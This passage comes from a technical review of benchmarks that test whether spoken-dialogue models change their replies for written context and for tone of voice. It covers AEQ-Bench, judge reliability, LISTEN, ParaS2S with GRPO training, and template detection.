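| Both feelings misread | No suitable level | 3 | 0 | 0 |
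| "Lucky you!" to both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The pairs at levels 4, 5 and 6 now have the same ratings because they all give each user something relevant. This loses some detail, but an evaluator who cares about stock wording can record it as a label without deciding whether a stock frame is better or worse than a shared sentence. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source system for scoring with marking schemes, supports this by allowing ranked criteria and unranked categories in the same scheme.

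The last two rows show what the extra rating adds. The pair that misreads both users changes as much as the best pairs do, but gets 0 for fit both times. "Lucky you!" scores 1 on AEQ-Bench's scale, the same as the bland pair in the first row, but it suits one user and would upset the other. If the same reply were right in both contexts, it would get 0 for change and 2 for fit each time.

Fit is harder to judge than change, because the rater has to decide what a situation calls for. Some raters might want sympathy before any mention of blood thinners. Raters should also be wary of giving a 2 to a reply that only names the emotion, such as "You sound worried". Miller and colleagues avoided this problem in their single-remark test by using replies that suited the speaker's emotion without naming it.

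The closest rating in AEQ-Bench is coherence, which Luo and colleagues apply to single replies. A reply counts as "good" if it is clearly relevant, logically consistent and appropriate to the situation. "Thanks for telling me. Friday isn't far off" would probably pass in either context, so coherence ratings can help identify wrong replies but do little to separate generic replies from helpful ones. The published scores also differ little between models, with the five that produce speech all averaging between 1.01 and 1.38 on a scale from 1 (good) to 3 (poor).

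Two ratings also take more work, because raters would make 693 judgements of change and 1,885 of fit for each model on AEQ-Bench, nearly four times as many as they make now. The evaluator should report how many groups have each combination of ratings instead of adding them. A sum would give 3 points to the pair that is wrong about both users, the same as the harmless reworded pair and one more than the identical replies in the first row.

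## Who scores the variation: human raters and model judges

GPT-5-mini assigned the published discrimination scores, with manual checking. Nine models each answered 693 groups of inputs, producing 6,237 groups of replies, far more than a few people could comfortably read. Luo and colleagues also had people rate a sample, and the agreement between these raters is the main evidence that different readers use the six-level scale in the same way.

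The 12 raters were university students who spoke fluent English. They rated replies to 180 items. Each discrimination score covers a whole group of items, and the 180 items form only 60 groups, 20 of which vary the tone. All the replies came from the five models that produce speech, so people rated none from the four text-only models, including Qwen-Audio, which has the highest published discrimination score.

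Luo and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for discrimination. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, with the rest coming from the raters. A value of 0.80 is high, though the other graded ratings did better, at 0.84 to 0.89. The statistic can describe either a single rater or the average of several, and Luo and colleagues don't specify which they used. If 0.80 describes the average of two raters, the figure for one rater is lower:

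0.80 ÷ (2 − 0.80) = 0.67

Either way, the figure describes the students' scores, not GPT-5-mini's. Luo and colleagues compare model judges with people on coherence, supportiveness and delivery, but not on discrimination, and they don't include GPT-5-mini. So a reader can't tell how often GPT-5-mini gives a 5 where a person would give a 4. Manual checking should catch gross errors, but a checker who has already seen a plausible 5 may well let it stand. The human scores for the 60 groups would be enough for a first comparison.

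### A lenient rule for agreement

For the other ratings, Luo and colleagues count how often two raters agree about a pair of models. They count the raters as agreeing if both rank the two models in the same order, if both score them equally, or if one scores them equally and the other separates them by no more than one level. For example, the raters agree if the first calls both replies "good" and the second calls one "good" and one "fair".

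| Compared with human raters | Coherence | Supportiveness | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 87.6% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.3% | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 57.3% | 66.3% |

These percentages look high partly because the rule is easy to satisfy on a three-level scale. Suppose two raters choose levels at random. Each is equally likely to put model A ahead, put model B ahead, or score them equally. The two raters give the same verdict in 1/3 of cases, and in another 8/27 one has a tie while the other has a one-level difference. The rule counts both as agreement, so the raters would agree in 17/27 of cases, or 63%, by chance.

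Chance agreement rises further when most replies get the same score. If both raters ignore the replies and call 80% of them "good" and 20% "fair" at random, they rank the models in opposite orders 2 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 5% of the time. Only opposite rankings count as a contradiction, so the raters are consistent the other 95% of the time. Coherence scores bunch near the top of the scale, while delivery scores are more spread out, so agreement on delivery is less likely to be due to chance.

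Luo and colleagues also tried a five-level scale for delivery, and agreement between an omni-modal judge and people dropped to 43%. Some of the drop comes from the scale itself, since random scoring would give only about 49% under the same rule. But 43% is no evidence that the judge could make the finer distinctions. Human raters preferred the Qwen-Omni models' delivery to GPT-4o's, but the model judges had the opposite preference.

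Discrimination's six levels may not cause similar trouble, because a discrimination judge compares written replies, which language models do much better than judging delivery from audio. Studies of judges that score text are better evidence on this point.

### Judges that read

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with experts and paid online workers in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The study uses 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a problem and the other offers support. Each dataset has its own questions, 21 in all, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Three of the researchers, all communication specialists, answered each dataset's questions for all 50 of its conversations, as did Gemini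 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This produced 3,150 ratings from experts and 3,150 from models, compared with 2,844 from online workers.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The human raters' 89.3% agreement on supportiveness in AEQ-Bench gives a kappa of 0.71 if chance agreement is 63%, and a negative kappa if it is 95%. Kumar and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a three-point disagreement counts much more than a one-point disagreement.

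The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between the online workers and the experts. The model's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the middle of three expert ratings, which is a steadier target than any one expert's rating. Agreement also varied widely between questions.

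| What the question asks about | Between experts | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Being appropriate to the conversation | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Agreement was high on features a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice. It was much lower on whether a reply was appropriate to the conversation, which is the question closest to adaptation. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every reply deserves the same score, so 0.23 may understate agreement, but it is still a poor basis for trusting a model to judge whether a reply fits.

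Untrained online workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Four workers each classified it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding or dismissing emotions. In one dataset, however, the people who had described their problems also rated the responses they received, and the workers agreed with them better than the experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers and the people seeking support both rated generously. If so, their closer agreement is weak evidence of the workers' judgement, but an expert rating still comes from someone other than the person who needed support.

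One of the four datasets is a pilot for Lend an Ear, the platform Kumar and colleagues later used in an experiment on comforting a language model. The pilot's six questions cover three things a supporter should do and three to avoid, including unsolicited advice. In the later experiment, a model judge scored the conversations on the same six points. Of the participants coached by a language model, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who got no feedback. The coach and the judge worked from similar principles, so some participants may have learned what raises the judge's scores. To check the scores, the researchers had independent raters choose the more empathic of two conversations, and the choices supported the judge's scores.

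A judge can apply a set of criteria reliably and still be wrong for another purpose. The advice "Ask the hospital whether she should restart her blood thinners" would lose points on Lend an Ear because nobody requested it, but on AEQ-Bench the same sentence is what makes the reply fit the situation.

The judges in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with trained students who rated therapy transcripts. All six models had overall intraclass correlations between 0.71 and 0.80 with the students. The choice of model mattered more for emotions. Over nine emotions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.74, about the same as the students' agreement with one another. So a current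 model can probably recognise emotion in writing about as consistently as a trained student. Neither study asked its judges to compare replies to the same words in different situations, which a discrimination score requires.

### An audit of judges that listen

GPT-5-mini scores text, so it can account for a speaker's angry tone only if the text describes it. A judge that accepts audio could work from the recording. Researchers already use such judges to score and train speech models, as Yang and colleagues do in ParaS2S. But an audio judge can still base its decision on the words, and Miller and colleagues designed their audit to detect this.

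Each item has one transcript, two recordings of it in different tones, and a reply suited to each recording. In the pairwise format, the judge gets one recording and both replies, and chooses the reply that fits. In the matching format, the judge gets both recordings and both replies, and matches each reply to a recording. Guessing is right 50% of the time in either format.

The single-turn test has 189 remarks, each spoken in two contrasting tones, such as anger and sadness. The multi-turn test has 500 pairs of conversations. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, which the assistant can't find, and later asks whether a hotel is known for clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. The user starts to sound frazzled after the seafood failure in one version and after the bathroom answer in the other. Both versions end with the user saying "Okay, that's all I need for now".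 One reply apologises about the seafood and the other about the bathrooms.

The next table gives each judge's accuracy when the prompt included a hint. For single remarks, the hint was to consider only the tone of voice. For conversations, the judge was told that the user's emotion changes at some point and asked to consider when and why.

| Judge | Single, pairwise | Single, matching | Multi-turn, pairwise | Multi-turn, matching |
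|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4% | 54.9% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4% | 53.6% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
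| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 48.7% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9% | 46.1% | 50.3% | not reported |

People did only the pairwise task. On single remarks, their median accuracy was 63%, so Gemini 3 Pro was about as good as a typical listener. On conversations, their median was 90%, while no model judge reached 55%. Without the hint, even Gemini 3 Pro fell to 55.2% on single remarks.

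The Gemini models were far better at matching than at pairwise judgment. Two recordings give a judge more evidence than one, but that explains only part of the gap. If a judge's errors on the two recordings are independent, a standard calculation predicts that 65% accuracy in the pairwise format would become about 71% in matching, but Gemini 3 Pro got 91%. A fixed preference for one of the replies, such as the more sympathetic one, could account for much of the rest. A judge that always picks the same reply scores 50% in the pairwise format, but this preference can't decide the answer in matching, where the judge has to assign both replies.

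How far one can trust a judge with the ratings discussed earlier depends on which rating it gives. Rating fit is harder than rating discrimination, because the judge sees one reply in one situation instead of seeing all the replies in a group together, as in matching. Miller and colleagues tried something close to a fit rating on the conversations by having five judges, three of them Gemini models, score each reply separately from 1 to 10. None of the five gave the right reply the higher score more than 52.4% of the time.

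### Finding out why a judge fails

A wrong answer could mean that the judge missed the tone, or that it detected the tone and still chose badly. To tell which, Miller and colleagues asked each judge three questions about every item. In the perception probe, the judge identifies the emotion the recording expresses. In the response-mapping probe, the judge is given the emotion in writing and picks the reply that suits it. The final judgment is the ordinary pairwise task. Each answer is right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes per item.

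| Perception | Response mapping | Final judgment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The judge fails throughout |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | It misses the tone |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It detects the tone but can't connect it to a reply |
| Right | Right | Wrong | It has both skills but doesn't combine them |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | It succeeds by accident |
| Wrong | Right | Right | It succeeds without having identified the tone |
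| Right | Wrong | Right | It succeeds without having shown it can map tone to reply |
| Right | Right | Right | It makes a reliable judgment |

These labels are more reliable for a whole test than for a single item. On single remarks, all three questions have two options, so the answers of a judge that guessed at random would match each row, including the last, 12.5% of the time.

Judges that look alike in the main results differ on the probes. The figures below are for single remarks. For the last column, the researchers added the judge's own guess about the emotion to the transcript and asked the judge to choose a reply based on the text.

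| Judge | Perception | Response mapping | Final judgment | Choice from its own written guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o mostly fails at perception. It can match a reply to an angry speaker but often fails to detect the anger. Gemini 2.5 Pro identifies the emotion 82% of the time but often fails to apply it when choosing a reply. On 26% of the items, it passed both probes and still chose the wrong reply. Asking for the emotion first and then the reply recovers most of this loss, so an evaluator who has to use such a judge should split the task this way.

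Splitting the task helps less with conversations. Even with every emotion supplied in writing, Gemini 3 Pro chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, well below people's accuracy from the recordings. The judge must also identify which of the assistant's failures upset the user, and better audio perception wouldn't help with that. Gemini 3 Pro answered all three questions correctly on 31% of these items, the best result of any judge.

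Miller and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The judges behaved much the same when human recordings replaced the synthetic voices in the single-turn test. The human raters could read a transcript while they listened, but giving the judges one made little difference. Some weaker judges strongly favoured whichever reply came first, and DeSTA2.5-Audio chose it 89.4% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias produced scores near 50% and did not inflate them.

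*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) also found large differences in what judges can detect in speech. When judges had to name one of eight emotions from the recording alone, their accuracy ranged from near the 12.5% base rate to 68%. Newer models may well do better than those in either audit, but an evaluator would have to test them before relying on their scores.

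### What counts as correct when listeners disagree

In the audit, the correct reply is the one written for the emotion that the speech software was told to express. The typical listener chose it 63% of the time on single remarks. The cue could be faint in every recording, or listeners could hear it plainly in 26% of the recordings and guess on the other 74%, getting half of those right (26% + 37% = 63%). In the second case, an evaluator could keep the clear recordings and discard the rest. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several listeners for each recording, because one listener's correct answer might be a guess.

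More listeners won't always produce a consensus. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two people judged whether the words and the voice matched in 180 acted recordings, and their kappa was only 0.46. Agreement was slightly lower, 0.42 on a similar measure, for recordings from MELD, one of AEQ-Bench's sources. Miller and colleagues accept that such disagreement can reflect real differences between listeners, so they report each person's accuracy separately.

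Suppose six out of ten listeners think a remark sounds angry and four think it sounds sad. If the evaluator counts only the reply to anger as correct, a judge that labels the remark sad gets no credit, even though four listeners agree with it. The evaluator could instead give it 0.4 of a point or leave the item out. Either is more defensible than assuming the remark sounds the way the speech software was told to make it sound. When the speaker is a real user, listeners can be wrong about what the user feels, so the user's own report is the better standard. No such report exists for a synthetic voice, and an actor's report only records the emotion they meant to convey.

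Researchers also need listeners' ratings to decide which of a judge's preferences are errors. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), judges and people compared recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker in different emotional tones. People preferred a sad recording to a neutral one only 21.7% of the time, and the judges averaged 40.3%. The judges' low scores for sad speech therefore match people's preference, which is even stronger. For happy speech, the figures were 40.7% for people and 53.1% for the judges, three of which significantly favoured the happy version. Such a judge could overrate a cheerful-sounding spoken reply, even to a user who has just described a bereavement.

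## How much replies change with context and with tone of voice

Models change their replies much more when the written context changes than when the speaker's tone of voice does. The table gives the AEQ-Bench scores Luo and colleagues report for nine models. Discrimination scores range from 1 (identical content) to 6 (contextually adapted), and naturalness scores from 1 to 4.

| Model version | Contexts: MELD | Contexts: GigaSpeech | Tones: EmoV-DB | Overall | Naturalness |
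|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-audio-preview | 4.85 | 4.38 | 2.17 | 4.22 | 3.95 |
| LLaMA-Omni2-7B | 4.81 | 4.79 | 2.70 | 4.47 | 3.85 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 5.15 | 4.95 | 3.08 | 4.74 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.14 | 5.02 | 2.77 | 4.71 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 4.38 | 4.63 | 2.34 | 4.17 | 3.89 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct | 4.63 | 3.85 | 2.93 | 4.00 | 2.82 |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 4.78 | 5.01 | 4.63 | 4.86 | 2.37 |
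| SALMONN-7B | 4.61 | 4.66 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 3.24 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.10 | 3.79 | 2.66 | 3.73 | 2.27 |

These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the scores don't describe the voice models people use at the end of 2026.

GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.85 and 4.38 for change across the two sets of contexts, both above "mostly different", but only 2.17 across tones of voice, just above "minor wording". Its tone score was the lowest of the nine models, although its replies were rated the most natural. Every model except Qwen-Audio scored at least 0.9 points lower on tone than on either set of contexts.

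Some of this gap comes from the test. The four replies in a tone group answer the same words in the same context, so even a perceptive listener would stay on one subject. Scoring the four reference replies in each tone group would show how high sensible replies can score, but Luo and colleagues don't report this. Still, random word choice alone could produce the small variation that a score near 2 represents.

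AEQ-Bench also rates whether a reply draws on both the written context and the recording. The rater works from a transcript of the recording, so the rating can show that a model used the speaker's words but not that it responded to their tone of voice. GPT-4o used both the context and the speaker's words in 82% of its replies, more than any other model.

### How little tone counts in the overall score

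Readers can learn almost nothing about tone from the overall score, because every group counts equally and the 109 tone groups make up only about 16% of it. GPT-4o scored 4.22 overall. It would still have scored 4.04 if it had given identical replies to every tone, and 4.83, just below Qwen-Audio, if it had adapted perfectly to every tone.

Giving the three collections equal weight lowers GPT-4o's score to (4.85 + 4.38 + 2.17) ÷ 3 = 3.80. Qwen3-Omni falls from 4.71 to 4.31 and Baichuan-Omni from 4.74 to 4.39. The ranking barely changes, because nearly every model is weak on tone. Context still makes up two-thirds of the score, because two of the three collections measure it. An even split between context and tone would lower GPT-4o's score to 3.39. No weighting is obviously right, so it makes more sense to report the context and tone scores separately.

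### High variation without a proper reply

Qwen-Audio ranks first for discrimination, with a score of 4.86, but eighth of nine for naturalness. Luo and colleagues explain that it often analyses the recording instead of talking to the speaker. A model that answers one recording with "The speaker sounds angry about a conflict" and another with "The speaker finds the conflict funny" changes its output a great deal with the tone, but neither reply is useful to the person who spoke.

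Luo and colleagues take Qwen-Audio's discrimination score of 4.63 on the tone groups as a sign of strong sensitivity to emotion. That is plausible, but the score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct.

Naturalness scores don't measure repetition across replies either, because raters judge one reply at a time. GPT-4o averaged 3.95, which means that about 95% or more of its replies got the top mark, "human-like chatting", even though they follow the standard order of analysis, suggestions and a closing question.

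The annotators' complaint that the Qwen-Omni models used template-style sentences is also hard to match to the scores. It fits Qwen2.5-Omni, which ranks seventh for discrimination, better than Qwen3-Omni, which ranks third. These observations come from interviews and a few examples, so they don't establish how often either model used a template.

### Why tone is harder than context

When context is written out, the model can read a description of the situation, but it has to interpret tone from audio. How these models are built probably makes this harder. Chen and colleagues point out that most audio models started as text models and may still rely more on words than on tone. Yang and colleagues add that spoken dialogue datasets rarely show how a reply should change with the user's speaking style, so models have few examples to learn from.

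LISTEN, the October 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, measures this preference by contrasting words with voice. In its 7,939 multiple-choice questions, a model must name the speaker's emotion from a transcript, a recording or both. In the neutral-wording condition, actors read sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall. The last column shows what a model would score on the recordings by always choosing the most common emotion.

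| Condition | Transcript | Recording | Both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds | | 15.7% | | 32.6% |

The 96.6% is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because the right answer for a neutral transcript is always "neutral" and a model can score well by giving that answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered "neutral" for many recordings in which the voice was clearly emotional.

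Other models did worse when they had a transcript as well as a recording. On neutral wording, Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8% and Qwen3-Omni from 29.3% to 25.3%. The transcript only repeated the words in the recording, but it seems to have made the models rely more on the neutral wording and less on the voice.

To find out how much of a score comes from such habits, Chen and colleagues calculate what a model would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random:

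expected accuracy = sum over emotions of (share of answers × share of recordings)

If a model answers "neutral" 70% of the time regardless of the recording, and 15% of the recordings are neutral, those answers alone give it an expected accuracy of 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected accuracy on the neutrally worded recordings, based only on how often it gave each answer, was 12.8%, which accounts for only part of its actual accuracy of 34.9%.

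The evidence that models use the voice is weaker in the other conditions. When words and voice conflicted, as in sarcasm, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 42.6%, scored clearly above the 39.0% that a model would get by always choosing the most common emotion. The models often labeled sarcastic remarks as ridicule or frustration, whatever the emotion was. On laughs and sighs, no model scored above 22.7%.

LISTEN tests whether a model can label emotions, but not how it replies to them. A model might label an emotion correctly and still give everyone the same advice, or it might respond well to a feeling it would mislabel.

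### Testing for the right reply to each tone

ParaS2S, released in November 2025, tests whether a spoken reply suits the way the user spoke. Yang and colleagues wrote 300 remarks for each of four categories (emotion, sarcasm, age and gender) and used speech software to voice each one in two contrasting ways. If the speaker sounds happy when saying "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", a good reply expresses excitement about the shops. If the speaker sounds angry, a good reply asks what worries them about the plan.

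A language model proposed the remarks and checked that their wording was neutral. To check that the style mattered to the reply, it wrote a reply to each version of a remark and discarded the remark if the replies were similar. It also rejected remarks that would sound odd in either style. Three people checked the recordings.

Comparing the two replies is a fairly easy test to pass, because a language model that knows one speaker is happy and the other angry can write different replies to almost anything. The emotion and sarcasm scores are more relevant here than the age and gender scores, which concern who the user is rather than how they feel.

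Yang and colleagues added 1,490 recordings from MELD and IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues. These recordings have no contrasting pairs, but they show how models handle human voices.

### A judge that can't rely on the words

When Yang and colleagues asked audio models to score replies directly, the models often guessed the tone from the words. The researchers therefore split the task among several programs. One transcribes the speech, others label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and another describes the tone of the reply in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 then uses this information to score the reply from 1 to 5.

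The labelling programs were trained on recordings of the same sentences spoken in different styles, a method called PolyTone. If one sentence is labelled "happy" in one recording and "angry" in another, a program can't learn the label from the words and has to use the voice.

| Judge | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|
| gpt-audio, scoring directly | 0.62 |
| Divided judge, ordinary training | 0.70 |
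| Divided judge, PolyTone training | 0.72 |
| Divided judge, given the user's true style | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing the work. PolyTone adds about 0.02 on average, and nearly twice that for emotion and sarcasm. The benchmark uses the last version because its creators already know how each user is supposed to sound. Describing the reply's tone in words also worked better than choosing an emotion label. Tones such as "reassuring" and "apologetic" matter a good deal in a reply but aren't in the usual lists of emotions.

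### Scores near 3

The next table gives ParaS2S scores for selected systems. The first row is a pipeline that transcribes the user's words, writes a reply from the text and reads it aloud, so the user's tone of voice cannot influence the reply. The last row is a similar pipeline that receives the correct transcript and speaking style as text.

| System | Emotion | Sarcasm | Human recordings | Overall |
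|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline without tone | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o audio | 3.63 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Gemini | 3.81 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.27 | 2.35 |
| Kimi-Audio after imitation | 4.09 | 4.29 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| Kimi-Audio after reinforcement learning | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.16 | 4.38 |
| Pipeline with the true style | 4.69 | 4.79 | 4.77 | 4.73 |

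An average score near 3 often means a model ignored the tone. If it gives the same cheerful reply to the happy and the angry speaker, it gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, which average 3. Two mediocre replies would also average 3, so readers need the separate scores to tell these cases apart.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing models do no better than the pipeline without tone. That seems right for sarcasm, where GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly below the pipeline. It is a little harsh for emotion, where GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni all scored at least half a point above it. But the judge's scores also depend on how the reply sounds, so a more suitable voice could explain part of that lead.

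### Training a model to respond to tone

The researchers then used their judge to train Kimi-Audio, an open model. In the first stage, it learned to imitate spoken replies suited to the user's style. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from their scores. Kimi-Audio produced eight replies to each recording, and a faster copy of the judge scored them. The method, called GRPO, compares each reply with the others in its group:

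advantage = (reply's score − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight replies ignore the tone and get the same low score, the model has nothing to learn from, so imitation comes first. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement with only five hours of examples, but with 20 hours the model did better than one trained by imitation alone on 100 hours.

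Imitation raised Kimi-Audio's overall score from 2.35 to 3.96, and reinforcement learning raised it to 4.38. A model whose only fault was ignoring tone would score about 3, so Kimi-Audio must have had other problems at the start, especially with human recordings, where it scored 1.27. Imitation probably fixed some of those problems too, so not all of the gain came from responding better to tone.

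The model may also have learned to give replies that score well with the automatic judge without being better, since closely related systems did the scoring in training and testing. Yang and colleagues therefore had ten people from outside the project rate a sample of the replies. Their average rating rose from 2.70 for the original model to 4.00 after imitation and 4.30 after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.56 for GPT-4o's voice mode. Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 8% with these listeners and 11% with the automatic judge, so most of the gain seems real.

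The training also had to preserve the model's other abilities. GRPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Kimi-Audio did much worse on general questions and instructions without this penalty, but learned less about tone when the penalty was too strong.

### Results from 2026

A model that can name an emotion won't necessarily act on it. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni. The models correctly named the emotion in a user's voice 75–93% of the time when the user asked about it, but averaged only 2.55 to 2.78 out of 10 when they had to notice the voice without being prompted.

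The contrast is striking, but the results are not fully comparable. The 10-point scores combine the content and sound of the reply, and WavBench also covers features such as accent and background noise. The naming task was also probably easy, because its recordings were synthetic and Li and colleagues discarded any in which an emotion classifier did not detect the intended emotion. Qwen3-Omni correctly named 93% of the emotions in WavBench, but only 29% of those in LISTEN's neutrally worded recordings.

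In longer conversations, the models' replies scored higher for content but lower for vocal style. Content scores rose from 1.1–2.4 in single exchanges to 4.4–4.9 in four-turn conversations, while vocal style scores fell from 2.5–3.5 to just over 1. A longer conversation gives a model more words to work with, much as a richer written context does.

Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models to judge replies instead of writing them. On their test of spoken emotional intelligence, models had to give each reply the correct score from 1 to 4.

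| Task | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking an emotion to an earlier event | 76.3% | 71.5% | 85.5% |
| Recognising basic cues in the voice | 40.0% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Noticing hesitation behind a firm plan | 34.0% | 45.8% | 82.0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 52.6% | 54.0% | 86.0% |

GPT-4o scored within ten points of people when the explanation was earlier in the conversation, but 48 points below them when a user's words expressed commitment and their voice suggested doubt. On 531 items from YouTube videos, its average fell to 36.0% and Gemini's to 43.3%. EmoS, a judge the researchers trained for this task, scored 83.8% on the main test and 62.9% on the YouTube items. As in ParaS2S, training for the task helped a great deal, though less with real speech.

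*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) included some slightly later models, such as an August 2025 version of GPT Audio and a December 2025 version of Qwen3-Omni-Flash. Its main scores compare each model with a rival, so they show which replies the judge preferred, not how often a model responded to tone. A manual check of Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio's replies in Chinese is more informative. The model failed on 67 of 190 everyday situations, and in 29 of those failures (43.3%) it had ignored cues in the voice. When a user said sarcastically that something was "perfect", Gemini replied that it was glad the user thought so.

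Those 29 cases are only 15% of the total, but they may understate the problem. Many of the remarks contain clues such as "haha" or "I've missed you so much", so a model could often reply well from the words alone. Liu and colleagues also list "template response" as a separate kind of failure. In their example, a laughing parent praises a child's drawing of a cat, and the model replies with a general remark about the innocence of children's paintings, missing both a detail in the words and the warmth in the voice.

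These 2026 results don't establish that the gap between context and tone has narrowed, because the tests use different scales and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. AEQ-Bench allows a closer comparison because it tested two generations of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. The tone score rose from 2.34 to 2.77, but the average for context rose from 4.51 to 5.08, so the gap grew slightly. Miller and colleagues' audit of judges is more encouraging. On single remarks, Gemini 3 Pro did somewhat better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and about as well as a typical listener, but it had to be told to consider only the tone of voice, an instruction users rarely give.

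## Finding the template beneath different words

People may suspect a template after reading a few replies, as Luo and colleagues' annotators did, but finding out how common it is requires a systematic comparison that goes beyond counting repeated words. Of the two invented replies below, one is to a woman whose father has died and the other is to a man who has just missed out on a job.

| Move | To the woman | To the man |
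|---|---|---|
| Expresses emotion | "I'm so sorry." | "Ugh, what rotten news!" |
| Restates the situation | "You lost your dad before you could say goodbye." | "Three interviews, then one curt email." |
| Treats the feeling as normal | "Anyone would be reeling." | "Feeling bitter makes sense." |
| Praises the person | "You were a devoted daughter." | "Reaching the final round took real skill." |
| Gives advice | "Let a neighbour cook tonight." | "Ask their recruiter for feedback." |
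| Gives a fact | "Hospices often run free support groups." | "Many firms keep runners-up on file." |

The two replies have no words in common, but they make the same six moves in the same order. Each also gives advice that would be useless to the person who received the other reply.

### What different measures detect

The simplest measure is word overlap:

overlap = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either text

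The two replies score 0. Researchers can also count shared runs of two, three or four words, which catches stock phrases such as "it sounds like". *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote in predictable styles, recognisable from their punctuation, emojis and use of certain words.

Measures of meaning similarity compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Because the score depends heavily on subject matter, it would probably understate how much the two replies, one about grief and the other about recruitment, have in common.

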